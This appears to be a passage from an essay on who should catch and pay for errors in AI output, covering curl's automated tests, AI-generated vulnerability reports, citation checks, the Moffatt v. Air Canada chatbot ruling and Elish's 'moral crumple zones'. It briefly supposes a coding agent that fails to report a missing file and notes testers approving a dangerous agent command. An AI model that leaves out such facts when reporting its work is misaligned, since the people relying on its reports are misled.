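An automatic check takes few resources to run and doesn't become less reliable with repetition. When somebody proposes a change to curl's code, about 200 automatic jobs build and test the program, and the maintainers spend no time on the change until it passes them all. According to Chiang, Stenberg gave this as the reason code submissions had not become a problem like the security reports. Anyone may still contribute, and a careless contributor wastes mostly computer time. However, people first had to spend years writing the tests.

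For most of the time the bounty ran, security reports had no comparable test because they were largely arguments in prose. Models have changed this too. Stenberg notes that reports now often come with a good reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. A project could require one and run it automatically before anyone reads the report. But Anthropic's 45 findings had reproducers, and most turned out to be ordinary bugs. The test can show that a fault exists, but a person still has to judge whether it could harm anyone.

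Citations allow a similar check. A journal's submission form could look up every reference in several databases and show the author any it can't find. Conferences have used such software to catch offenders after submission, but running it earlier would let authors correct errors instead of being punished for them. Authors could also deal with the false alarms. Looking up wrongly flagged references could take the organisers of a conference as large as ICLR 2026 about 390 hours. Divided among the authors, that is little more than a minute per paper, and each author should already know where she found the source.

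Law firms could do the same by not letting anyone file a brief until software has found every case it cites. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers knew their firm's rule but none of them followed it, so an automatic check would have helped more than another training module.

Checking references early can hide an author's carelessness. An author who learns that a reference doesn't exist may read the literature and correct the argument, or may substitute a real paper with a similar title. The substitution replaces an error that anyone could prove with one that is much harder to notice. Early checks also deprive gatekeepers of a useful sign of carelessness, since invented references are among the few kinds of evidence on which arXiv will act. Fewer false references therefore won't always mean that authors have read more of their sources.

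When a language model answers using a search tool, its links usually lead to real pages because they came from the search. But the model still writes the sentence beside each link, and that sentence may drop a condition, combine two findings, or add something that isn't on the page. For example, a claim about shared taxis combined with public transport can become a claim about autonomous vehicles in general.

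Developers can prevent some of these errors by having the software copy quotations directly from the document, so that the model cannot alter them. They can also use a second model to compare each claim with its source. Suppose a report contains 200 cited claims, of which 22 are unsupported, the same share that Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI summaries. If the second model catches 80 per cent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the supported ones, the writer has about 27 claims to check instead of 200. At 15 minutes each, she needs less than seven hours instead of 50. Four or five unsupported claims would remain, perhaps more if both models tend to misread the same kinds of passage. This safeguard still depends partly on the writer, because she has to open the sources for the flagged claims.

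STOC offered authors submitting to its 2026 conference an optional check of their mathematics by a tool built on Google's Gemini model. It promised that the programme committee would not see the tool's comments. This privacy matters because an author who fears that a reviewer will read the criticism has a reason to avoid the check. Because the check was optional, it could not reach authors who didn't care enough to request it.

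### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A court can change who pays for an error without changing the product or the user's behaviour. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel. The answer included a link to the page with the correct rule, but he did not check it.

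Air Canada refused him the refund, so he went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

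Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was accurate and another was not, so he did not accept that a link to the correct information excused the false answer. His decision fits how people behave, since they rarely open the sources under an AI summary.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's advice to a customer about its own prices, not a professional's use of a general chatbot. Moffatt's conversation also took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the company's chatbot may not have used a large language model. But Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology, because he treated the chatbot's answer like any other statement on the site.

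### Who should carry the duty

One reason to agree with him is that a company can check its chatbot's answers in far less time than its customers can. Suppose 100,000 customers a year ask an airline's chatbot about refunds. If each spends five minutes checking the answer, together they spend more than 8,000 hours. An employee could compare the chatbot's answers with the refund policy in a few days. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in the airline's position the cheapest cost avoider, and argued that the law should generally make that party bear the loss.

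The same principle often points to the user. A lawyer who pastes a model's paragraph into a court filing knows which state's law applies and what her client said on the phone, and she can look up a case in three minutes. The developer doesn't know any of these facts, or even that the paragraph will be filed. The lawyer also chose to use the model and gains from the time it saves. If the developer had to pay for every error regardless of how people used the answer, it might stop its model from answering legal and medical questions at all, which would most hurt people who can't afford a professional.

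Compensation can also make users less careful. A lawyer who could recover every loss from a developer would have little reason to check the cited cases. But limited liability can make developers less careful too. Their consumer terms cap what they owe, so an error that costs a customer $20,000 costs them almost nothing directly. They still have commercial reasons to improve their models. The reports to curl became more accurate without any developer having to compensate curl's maintainers for the bad ones.

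Companies can also see patterns that individuals can't. A developer can test a chatbot on thousands of questions, find that it often gets election deadlines wrong, and have it refer users who ask about them to official websites. A voter who gets a wrong deadline learns about only one error, probably too late, so it makes little sense to ask every voter to discover the same fault separately.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) raises a different objection to blaming users. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can take the blame for something they had only limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which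 operators had to respond to confusing information from automated systems.

Her idea applies to a programmer who approves 50 harmless requests from a coding agent and then a dangerous one, as nearly all of Anthropic's paid testers did at that stage. A company that knows this and still relies on the programmer's approval has given him a task that most people fail. Blaming him for approving the command won't prevent the next accident. Anthropic responded better by replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

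Elish's argument fits Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer, much less well. He had access to the cases, knew that models invent quotations, and could have delayed or corrected the brief. Professionals could misuse the argument by blaming the software when they had skipped their own checks. How well it fits depends on whether the person had the time, information and authority to prevent the mistake. A junior employee who must approve 300 AI-written letters a day may have none of these, even if her contract makes her responsible for every letter.

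The duty can also be shared. An airline should be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers about fares, and a lawyer for the cases she cites. If an agent fails to report that a file is missing, the developer is better placed to prevent the omission, but the accountant who uses the total should still know how many files there should be. A company that requires staff to use a model and sets the pace of their work has little justification for passing the whole loss to the person who clicked "approve".

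The work was divided in a similar way when Anthropic scanned curl, although there was no legal dispute. The company's system labelled 45 findings as vulnerabilities, and volunteers and a few paid developers had to determine that 40 of them were not. With one change, Anthropic could make the system apply that label more strictly in every project it scans. Until it does, each project's maintainers have to sort the findings themselves. Stenberg has written that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.
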